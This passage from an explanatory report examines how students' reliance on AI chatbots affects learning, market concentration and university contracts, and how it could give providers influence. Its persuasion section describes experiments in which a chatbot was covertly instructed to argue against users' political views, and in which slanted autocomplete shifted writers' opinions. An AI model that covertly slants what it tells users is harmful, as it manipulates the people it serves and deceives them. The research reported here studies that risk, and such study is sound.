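Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little to gain from finding that one harms learning, although the paper also mentions the "learning modes" that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. The study's limits matter more than who paid for it. It lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. People learned less about a new tool and would have been less ready to check code written with it, but the study doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a month in a real job. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger loss with agents,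 which need even less input from the programmer.

People don't always need the skill themselves to check AI's work. Software tests catch many errors in code, and computers can verify some mathematical proofs step by step. The skill matters more for checking a history essay or a medical diagnosis, where there is no easy automatic check and a confidently stated mistake looks much like a correct answer.

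### Skills that later learning depends on

A 13-year-old who never learns to add fractions will struggle with algebra, even if an adult could leave the fractions to a machine. This is the strongest reason to treat school differently from work, though the evidence is partly indirect. Children who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics, but some would probably have struggled anyway. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that losses build up in this way in China, where marks kept falling for about six months.

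People with more knowledge also seem to learn more from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more from Gemini. But another study they cite found that when adults with less education later did a task without AI, they kept some of the gains they had made with it.

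In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied the willingness to keep trying, which all later learning requires. They paid American adults on a research website to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions from SAT practice tests. A randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem without losing pay.

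| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / no AI) | Skipped (AI group / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss because its screening left more weak participants in the AI group. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The screening removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

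In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving out the assistant and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that disappeared when the assistant did, in case the sudden change itself discouraged people. The loss fell from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD. The difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24), so the best-designed of the three experiments does not clearly show that people gave up more.

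Liu and colleagues suggest that the harm was concentrated among people who used the assistant to get answers. In the second experiment, these people solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. But people in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. Neither group had help while practising, so the gap probably comes from who chose to ignore the assistant. The same kind of selection could explain part of the answer-seekers' poor result, although the groups' scores beforehand did not differ significantly.

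The researchers offer two explanations for giving up. After watching AI finish a problem in seconds, people may feel that ordinary effort takes too long. They also miss the chance to discover what they can do by themselves. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the comparison group had just practised on up to a dozen similar problems. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments are better evidence about practice and motivation on the day than about lost ability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

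### Who sets the terms

People who can't do a task themselves have to accept the supplier's price and its product's answers. A calculator keeps working for years after it is bought, and any other maker's calculator gives the same result. A chatbot is a service that its provider can change or reprice at any time. None of the learning experiments tests this objection. Its strength depends on how easily people can switch providers and what a provider could do with its position.

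### Brain recordings and their critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) did most to popularise the idea that using AI causes lasting damage. Its 54 participants, most of them college students from five universities around Boston, had 20 minutes to write each essay on an SAT question, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*. Eighteen wrote with GPT-4o, eighteen with a search engine and eighteen with no tools, in three sessions over four months. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those from the AI group wrote without tools and those from the no-tool group used AI.

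Participants who used ChatGPT had the weakest measured connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when former ChatGPT users wrote without AI. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think less well later.

In a 2026 comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues calculate that a design like this would need about 159 participants. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues reported one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places, and ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they allowed for chance findings. Weaker connections between electrodes might reflect a change of strategy or attention rather than less thinking. The people who swapped also wrote on topics they had already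 covered, so familiarity may have affected their results.

The search engine group is another problem for "cognitive debt". Its members also had outside help, yet they could quote their essays just as well as the group with no tools. The safer reading is that people remember little of a text they did not write. That is not evidence about whether their brains work worse the following year.

Surveys can't settle the matter either. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, who found that heavier AI users did worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. But people who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more, which could also explain the result.

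### Could a society forget what it knows?

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, and two colleagues at MIT argue that everyone, not just the student, could lose if individuals stop learning. Their purely theoretical paper, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), presents a mathematical model of how that might happen.

Good decisions in the model require both general and personal knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a short summary of the paper by MIT's Stone Center, which published it, uses the example of investors. They need to know how stocks differ from bonds, which is general knowledge, and how much risk they can bear, which is personal. They learn both at once when they study the subject. The personal knowledge benefits only them, but a little of the general knowledge reaches other people through conversation, books or the internet.

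Suppose the main reward for a decision is proportional to the chance that the community is close enough to the truth about the general facts, multiplied by the chance that the person deciding is close enough to the truth about their own situation. If the community knows nothing about the general facts, the reward is zero however well the person knows their own situation. Studying teaches people about their own situation and also adds slightly to the general knowledge available to those who come later. AI advice teaches people about their own situation without adding to general knowledge, so as the advice gets better, people gain less from studying and do less of it. Nobody takes the loss of general knowledge into account, because each person's contribution is too small to notice.

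General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases, laws and technologies appear. In the model, next period's stock is 1 / (1/(X + E) + s), where X is the current stock, E is what everyone's studying adds and s is how quickly the world changes. If X is 2, E is 2 and s is 0.25, the new stock is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, so knowledge holds steady. If AI cuts studying by half, E falls to 1 and the stock drops to about 1.7. The stock would settle near 1.56 if E stayed at 1, but a smaller stock makes studying less rewarding, so people study even less and the stock falls further.

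The size of that fall depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut back on studying when it benefits them less. An elasticity of 4 means that when the benefit of a little more study falls by 10%, people cut their effort by about a third. Below 4, better AI shrinks the stock of knowledge without destroying it. Above 4, knowledge declines towards zero in communities that start with too little of it, and in every community once AI's advice is accurate enough. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

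In the model, moderately accurate AI can still make people better off, because they gain more from its advice than they lose in shared knowledge. Past a certain accuracy, they lose more than they gain. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who first blocks AI's advice completely while shared knowledge recovers, then caps its accuracy. Better ways of sharing human knowledge always help in the model, and they would be much easier to introduce than these limits.

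### Testing the model's assumptions

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) calls the model's pivotal unknown. Homework time in the Chinese county fell by about 30% once students used AI, but we can't calculate an elasticity from this because we don't know how far the payoff to studying had fallen. The threshold of 4 also depends on the model's particular formulas, and it changes if studying adds to general knowledge in a different proportion.

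The basic version of the model also assumes that AI creates no general knowledge, but AI already creates some in mathematics, where it can prove new theorems that a computer then checks. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension. In it, the stock of knowledge never reaches zero but still falls as AI's advice improves, provided people's contributions still matter. There is less to worry about if those contributions come to matter less.

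In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes that people within a generation are identical and that generations don't overlap. In a real society, older people pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on when knowledge collapses. They would at least slow the decline, but only while some of them had learned the subject themselves.

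The closest real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access was restricted. Private chats with AI leave no answer for the next person to find, and in the model this is how the stock of shared knowledge shrinks. But some of the same reasoning may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as company websites. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share more valuable knowledge.

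Students' use of AI would harm shared knowledge only indirectly. A 15-year-old's algebra homework adds nothing to what humanity knows, so the damage would come later, if fewer people learned enough to become the doctors, programmers and researchers who do add to it. Schools can also weaken this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make people's effort less responsive to AI. Compulsory courses and supervised exams probably do the same.

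### Which losses could students recover from?

The reluctance to try that Liu and colleagues found on two of their three tasks is the loss most likely to fade, since it followed only a few minutes with AI. People can probably also recover skills they have neglected. Aviation regulators rely on this when they tell airlines to keep pilots in practice, and an adult who has forgotten long division can relearn it in an afternoon. These are reasonable but untested guesses, because none of the AI studies described here tried to reverse such losses by retraining people.

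Skills that students never learned are a bigger concern. An adult can learn algebra at 25, but by then may have missed the courses and jobs that required it. Even a temporary gap can have permanent consequences, since a low mark on the Zhongkao at about 15 can keep a Chinese student out of a good high school.

There is little evidence on how long losses last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later retained less. *PAUSE* describes the loss found in the ALEKS study by Rismanchian and colleagues as "durable", but the ALEKS records do not follow the same students to see whether a loss persists. The Middlebury study found a gain a week later. In the Chinese county, losses lasted as long as students kept using AI, and the published results do not show what happened to students who stopped.

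No study could yet have followed students who use AI into adult life, because a student who was 13 when ChatGPT came out is about 17 now.

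## How few firms do students depend on, and how hard would it be to leave?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together receive 93% of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites. So a student outside China who depends on AI almost certainly uses one of these three firms, usually OpenAI. Students can switch providers much more easily than universities can.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with ten equal firms scores 1,000. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

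The widest set of recent market shares is in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Momentic that uses estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits, Google's Gemini 24.7%, Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, DeepSeek 3.5%, Grok 1.9%, Perplexity 0.8% and Microsoft Copilot 0.7%. The squares of these shares add up to 3,968, which is more than twice the threshold and about the score of a market with two and a half equal-sized firms.

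The market was far more concentrated in May 2025, when ChatGPT had 79% of visits and the index was about 6,350. The index had fallen to about 3,840 by April 2026 because Gemini and Claude had grown, and it has risen slightly since.

These figures cover all users, not just students, and they count only websites. Other ways of counting give very different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that includes sessions in mobile apps, where ChatGPT is much stronger. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counts monthly users instead and puts ChatGPT below half, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian news report. Hale (2026) reported the fall below half as a milestone in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.

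| What the estimate counts | When | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | June 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 3,050 |
| Website visits, worldwide | Oct 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | about 3,970 |
| Website visits, US | Oct 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | about 4,460 |
| Website and app sessions | Sept 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | about 6,700 |

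The chatbot market is highly concentrated whether measured by users or by sessions, and OpenAI has the largest share on both measures. Someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a month and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but adds thirty sessions to ChatGPT and one to Gemini. User counts therefore show how many people already have an alternative, while session counts show which chatbot they rely on.

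### Which chatbots students use

Surveys of students also put ChatGPT well ahead. In a Pew survey of American teenagers, reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 59% had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot and 3% Claude. At California State University (CSU), a public system with more than 470,000 students, 84% of student respondents to its own survey used ChatGPT. But the typical respondent there used three AI tools, and students in a 2024 survey across 16 countries, described in Campus Technology's *Survey* (2024), used an average of 2.1.

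Students who use several AI tools may still depend on one firm, because many specialised tools run on models from the same few providers. Stephenson and Armstrong found that the share of British undergraduates using AI to generate text, with tools such as ChatGPT, fell from 64% to 56% in a year, and they suggest that students may be moving to more specialised tools. They also found that about 38% used AI to summarise textbooks or ask questions about them, with tools such as Kortext (which sponsors the survey), and 37% used it to improve their writing, with tools such as Grammarly.

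A ready-made account may steer students towards one chatbot. In the Middlebury trial, students could use any AI tool, but ChatGPT was already open on their computers. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised ChatGPT use by 60.2 percentage points and use of all other models by 2.9 points, though the 2.9-point rise could be chance. Treated as market shares, these increases would give a concentration index of about 9,100. But students already preferred ChatGPT at the time, and the trial can't separate the effect of that preference from the effect of the open tab.

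American University's Kogod School of Business in Washington offers a cleaner example, because it gave all its students the paid version of Perplexity, which few people choose for themselves. Perplexity gets under 1% of chatbot visits worldwide, but at Kogod it was one of the two most used tools, along with ChatGPT. Gemini was third, at about 37%. The licence had less effect on which models students liked, as undergraduates named ChatGPT as their favourite and graduate students preferred Claude.

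Students in the Chinese county depend on different firms. The most popular tools there were Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen, according to Strömberg and colleagues, and each comes from a different Chinese company. Five firms with equal shares would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the lowest score possible for five firms, so this market would still count as highly concentrated. But a student there has five domestic suppliers to choose from. The leading tool varies elsewhere too. In September 2026, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy and close behind it in Vietnam, while ChatGPT had 68% of visits in Britain.

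### How providers get into universities and schools

Providers sell campus versions of their chatbots, which usually have stronger privacy protection and higher limits than the free ones. CSU was OpenAI's largest university customer when it renewed its contract in May 2026. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that CSU paid $17 million for the first 18 months, under a contract awarded without competitive bids. CSU says it chose its AI partners through an extensive, multi-layered process. Local News Matters (2026) reports that the renewal costs $13 million a year for three years, about 15% more per year than before. CSU can cancel each year with notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*.

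The University of California (UC), a separate system, got a much lower price six months later. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that UC will pay $1.2 million for a year starting 1 December 2026. The agreement also includes OpenAI's coding tool.

| Buyer | Provider | Term | Price per year | Price per person covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
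| CSU | OpenAI | Three years from mid-2026 | $13 million | about $24 |
| University of Colorado | OpenAI | Three years from 2026 | $2 million | $20 |
| UC | OpenAI | One year from December 2026 | $1.2 million | about $2 |

The last column divides the price by the number of people entitled to an account. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that only about 47% of CSU's students and staff had activated their accounts, so CSU's price per account in use is about $52, roughly double the figure in the table. UC's price is so low that it is hard to explain by bargaining alone. The CSU and UC agreements may offer different levels of service, or OpenAI may be willing to earn very little from UC to win half a million users. The Colorado terms come from Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026).

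Staff and students have objected to both Californian deals. CSU faculty delivered a petition against theirs in January 2026, when the system faced $144 million in budget cuts. They argued that ChatGPT Edu was not designed for education. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reports that students at San Diego State University called on CSU to cancel its deal in October. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that UC faculty called their system's agreement "unwise". Supporters at CSU reply that students who can't afford a subscription would otherwise have only the limited free version, and that personal accounts protect data less well. These are reasonable arguments for buying some chatbot, but not for choosing one provider over another.

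Anthropic sells to universities too. Syracuse University gave more than 30,000 students and staff access to Claude in 2025, and Champlain College in Vermont gave its students access to the paid version until June 2027. The Chicago Maroon reports that the University of Chicago is giving its students free Claude accounts starting in the 2026–27 academic year.

Google has a different advantage. Many institutions already use its email and document software, so it can add Gemini to a service they already have. In 2025 it also offered a free year of its paid plan, which normally costs about $20 a month, directly to university students in the United States and several other countries.

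Some universities avoid choosing one provider. Stanford UIT's *New AI Tools for Stanford Arrive June 30* announced campus licences for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in a pilot that runs until August 2027. Many research groups there had been buying the tools separately, and Stanford expected to get better prices and data protection by buying centrally.

Whole countries have signed up too. In February 2025 Estonia announced that OpenAI would supply a version of ChatGPT to the country's upper secondary schools, beginning with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. A single national buyer can bargain harder than a school and could move every classroom to another provider at once, but a bad choice would affect every school.

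Providers also pay to train teachers. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to an academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. That is under $60 a teacher, which is little to pay for an introduction to so many classrooms. But teachers need some training whoever pays for it, and three rival sponsors are less likely than one to steer them all to a single product.

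### What it would cost to leave

Most students would lose little by leaving their saved history behind. They no longer need last term's answers, and a new chatbot can answer the next question without having seen them. Strömberg and colleagues note that Doubao and DeepSeek work in a web browser without an account, though they then remember nothing from earlier conversations, and that most students use the apps, which require an account. Saved history matters more for long projects, or when a chatbot tutor has built up a record of what a student gets wrong. The main chatbots let users download their past conversations, but a rival chatbot can't always make good use of them.

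Habit is harder to judge because the market data are mixed. ChatGPT's monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, even as its share of all visits fell from 78% to 57%. Its rivals grew mainly by attracting extra visits, so few people seem to have abandoned ChatGPT. But users have taken up and dropped other chatbots quickly. Claude's visits more than doubled between February and March 2026, while Perplexity's fell by 60% in the year to October.

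These figures are better evidence about adults than about teenagers. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, finds that Claude's users also tend to visit sites for programmers and professionals. A student who uses ChatGPT for homework may be slower to switch chatbots than a programmer who compares models for work.

Integration with other software is probably the biggest obstacle for an institution that wants to change providers. The Claude accounts at Chicago can read, create and change files in folders the user chooses, and the university plans to connect them to its own systems. An instructor who has built a course tutor on one provider's model would have to rebuild it on another and test it again, since the new model might give away answers that the old one withheld. Universities can make switching easier by offering several models through one interface,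 as Harvard's AI Sandbox does with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Staff training should carry over fairly well to a new provider, because people use all the main chatbots by typing questions into a box. Legal and administrative work is harder to transfer, since a new provider requires another contract, another security review and new instructions for staff. The University of California, for example, must issue set terms of use to everyone who uses OpenAI's service under its 2024 purchasing agreement (University of California, *OpenAI*, 2024).

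Nobody outside the companies knows what prices will be once the early agreements end. UC's agreement lasts only a year. Colorado's central system office is paying for only the first year, so someone else will have to pay $2 million a year after that. CSU's bill went up on renewal, but LAist reports that the new contract covers up to 675,000 users, so the price per person may have fallen. At UC Davis, the price of a staff licence fell 40%, from $240 to $144 a year, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. That contract also introduced daily usage limits and a weekly allowance of credits, so part of the saving may come from a reduced service.

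Competition has kept prices down so far. But a university could build its courses around a cheap chatbot and later have to pay much more, or accept tighter limits, because switching to another would disrupt teaching.

### Harvard's change of default

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences has already made a change of this kind. It offered ChatGPT Edu to students and staff as a pilot, and warned in *ChatGPT Edu for FAS Faculty, Students, and Staff* that accounts would need budget approval after June 2026. In May, *Expanded Access to Generative AI Tools at FAS* (Stubbs, Jelinkova and Thornber, 2026) told users that they could keep ChatGPT if they filled in a form by 15 June, whereas Gemini needs no form. They could also request other tools, but the letter encouraged them to settle on one.

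Christopher Stubbs, who advises the faculty on AI, told The Harvard Crimson that undergraduates had used the official ChatGPT accounts far less than expected, according to a summary by Claw Times. Some students suspected the university had provided the accounts to catch plagiarism, which Stubbs denied.

So a rich university could demote its main chatbot within months with little disruption, partly because students had never come to rely on the official accounts. Those students may still have used ChatGPT, since anyone can open a personal account in a minute. Most CSU students would probably do that if their system cancelled its contract, so ending a contract doesn't necessarily end students' dependence on the provider.

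Gemini became the default at Harvard because it came with software the university already used. The Bok Center's *Generative AI Resources for Faculty* lists it as available at no charge and integrated with Harvard's Google Workspace. A university that leaves one AI provider may therefore move to another that is even harder to leave, because it also supplies the university's email, documents and storage.

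### The earlier spread of Google's tools

Google's software spread through American schools in the 2010s much as chatbots are spreading now. Google gave schools its email, documents and classroom software for free, and manufacturers sold cheap laptops, called Chromebooks, that ran Google's operating system. By 2017 more than half of American primary and secondary students, over 30 million children, used Google's education apps. Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices shipped to American schools.

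Schools that wanted to leave Google would have had to move years of files, create new accounts for every student, retrain teachers and perhaps replace the laptops. In 2021 Google announced that it would end unlimited free storage for schools and universities and, from 2022, give each institution 100 terabytes to share among all its users. Large universities that had stored far more had to delete files or pay, since moving them elsewhere would also have been expensive.

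Students can leave a chatbot much more easily than a school can leave Google Workspace, because a school needs its old documents, while few people need their old chats. But if chatbots start to store coursework, keep records of each student's progress and manage files, as the Claude accounts at Chicago can, schools will find them harder to leave too.

Control of school software has not so far given Google control of what students use, because teenagers with phones can ignore the school's choice. Google's software was already in most American schools when ChatGPT came out, yet more than twice as many teenagers in the Pew survey had used ChatGPT as had used Gemini.

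### Rivals and open-weight models

The leaders' shares change quickly, which is the strongest evidence against a lasting hold by one firm. In the 12 months to October 2026, ChatGPT's share of website visits fell by 16.5 percentage points, while Gemini's rose by 10.7 and Claude's by 9.4. Gemini's share has fallen since peaking at 28.6% in June. A firm that raised its prices sharply or made its chatbot much worse would probably lose many students, because most know of an alternative and often have an account with one.

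Smaller rivals offer less protection than their number suggests. The OECD's team found that people who use other chatbots almost always also use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the small services mostly add to a large one rather than replace it. An index based on visits can't show this overlap. It also can't show whether the big three would compete on what matters to schools, such as privacy or guardrails, and switching helps a school only if a rival offers better terms.

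Open-weight models are another alternative. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a trained model runs on, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The maker can stop releasing new versions but can't withdraw or change the price of the copies people already have. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for most schoolwork. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which Qwen-72B, an older open-weight model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, correctly answered around 90% of questions from Chinese school homework, practice sets and mock exams. The questions were freely available online, so the model may have seen some in training, but newer models are much stronger.

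A school system could run such a model on its own servers or pay any of several hosting companies to run it. Either option would let it credibly threaten to leave when it negotiates with OpenAI or Google. The school system would need technical staff, security, and an interface good enough that students choose it over ChatGPT. Low uptake at Harvard suggests that the interface and students' trust could be the hardest part. Few students would set up a model themselves. Most would use an app such as DeepSeek's, and so would still depend on a provider.

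None of these alternatives makes students less dependent on AI itself. Total visits to the seven chatbots rose by 27% in the year that ChatGPT's share fell sharply.

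## How could dependence give AI firms influence over society?

Several writers argue that people who learn through AI will come under the influence of the firms that supply it. Their versions differ, but the full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people learn through the products of a few firms.
2. These people do not gain the ability to do the work, or to check it, alone.
3. Leaving a provider is costly.
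4. The provider decides what its product says, to whom and at what price.
5. The provider can therefore shape what people believe and what they can do.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic receive nearly all visits to the large chatbots outside China. A student with a personal account can easily leave a provider, but leaving is harder for a university. Providers control their products, though they can't fully predict what their models will answer.

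Some kinds of influence don't need all four premises. A chatbot can change the opinions of someone who could have written the essay without it. Being unable to work without AI matters more when a provider raises prices or withdraws a service, because people who can do the work themselves lose less. It may also make students' opinions easier to influence, since a student who can't check an answer is less likely to notice a slant in it.

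### Who makes the argument

In *AI is changing education*, Kimberley Hardcastle, who teaches business and marketing at Northumbria University, expects university students to judge ideas more by how well a chatbot explains them and less by their own analysis. If a handful of companies own the main means of producing knowledge, Hardcastle writes, "they control how we understand the world." The companies' training data, biases and commercial incentives would then determine what people read and write.

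Lindebaum (2025), in *The transformation of epistemic agency and governance in higher education*, calls language models an "epistemic technology", meaning one that affects who produces knowledge and what kind they produce. An article in Times Higher Education, *AI threatens universities' ability to bolster democracy*, adds that the damage would be hard to undo, because universities would need the abilities they had lost. Of these arguments, this one depends most on learning loss. An opinion article in The Irish Times (2025) argues that worries about plagiarism distract from the question of who owns the production of knowledge.

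In *Four AI Companies Dominate How Most People Reason*, Lacort makes the boldest claim, that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are gaining a monopoly over patterns of reasoning, but offers no data for it. All these writers describe what could happen, and none measures how much influence a provider has.

### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that people could lose influence even if no firm seeks power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's labour and thinking. A government that relies on taxes from skilled workers has a good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

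If AI does more of the work, governments and companies need people less, and people lose the leverage that being needed gave them. Governments and employers also have less reason to pay for education and training. Losses in one area can worsen losses in another, for example when companies use their AI profits to influence policy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to affect what happens to them, without anyone planning it.

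Students who outsource their work to AI might speed this up, because graduates who can't do more than a chatbot have less to offer an employer. But even if every student learned as much as before, the argument would still hold if AI became cheaper than skilled people. Exam results are therefore weak evidence for or against it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness because the same scenarios describe economies and governments decaying, and someone would have to keep paying for better AI during the decline.

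### Changing opinions in an open argument

A chatbot can change people's minds during a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a message written by AI, which implies that the conversation moved them about 10 points in total. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

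Most of AI's persuasive effect fades over time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, at least as large a share as for human persuaders. In another experiment from the paper, Claude and professional fundraisers each asked people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

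These experiments had people argue about politics with a chatbot built to win the argument. Few people would start that conversation outside an experiment, and a provider can't force them to.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a provider could covertly change users' political views during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered an eight-week experiment that ended in late September 2026.

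Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One used the ordinary chatbot throughout. Another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave a natural opening. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, as part of the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

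The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them about ten times as much, by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden instructions shifted it by 1 point, which could be chance.

Hidden persuasion did so little partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject. Velez and colleagues then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, typically in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open argument.

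The slanted argument's rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did get the argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as people whose chats offered few, but they did not move further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up.

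These results are reassuring about adults who use a chatbot for recipes and work. Homework is different because the assignment often supplies the topic. If a teacher sets an essay on basic income, students have a reason to discuss it with a chatbot, whereas this chatbot could discuss such a topic only after a user raised it.

In a side experiment in the same study that is closer to homework, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, five times the effect of the hidden persuasion, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The participants were paid adults, so the result is only a rough guide to how a slanted chatbot could affect a class of 15-year-olds.

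### Writing assistants with a slant

Writing assistants also create an opportunity for influence whenever someone writes with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards that side, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions did too.

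Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People's attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Co-author Mor Naaman called this effect "the subtlest of manipulations." Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons.

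Biased AI autocomplete shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among those who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Particle.news is a news aggregator and a weak source for an exact figure. If the figure is right, autocomplete moved people about as far as the open argument did in the study by Velez and colleagues (0.49 points). Most people noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views, and warnings about bias did little to reduce the effect.

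Search engines can also show AI-written opinions to people who never open a chatbot. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results, some with an AI summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position. Attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page.

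| Experiment | How the AI argued | Shift in opinion | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Openly, in one conversation | About 10 points out of 100 | Straight after; 36–42% left a month later |
| Velez and colleagues | Openly, in one conversation | 0.36 SD | Straight after |
| Velez and colleagues | Favourable view in a set discussion | 0.17 SD | Within the study's third week; 0.10 SD left three weeks later |
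| Velez and colleagues | Hidden, in passing, for eight weeks | 0.03 SD | At the end of the eight weeks |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted autocomplete | About 0.5 points on a five-point scale | Straight after |

The larger effects come from situations where everyone is exposed to the slant and researchers measure opinions immediately afterward. Of these, autocomplete is the most worrying for students, because many already write with such tools and hidden slant seems to shift opinions there. But nobody has tested whether the effect lasts a month or grows when someone uses a slanted assistant for years.

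### Do people who use the same AI come to think alike?

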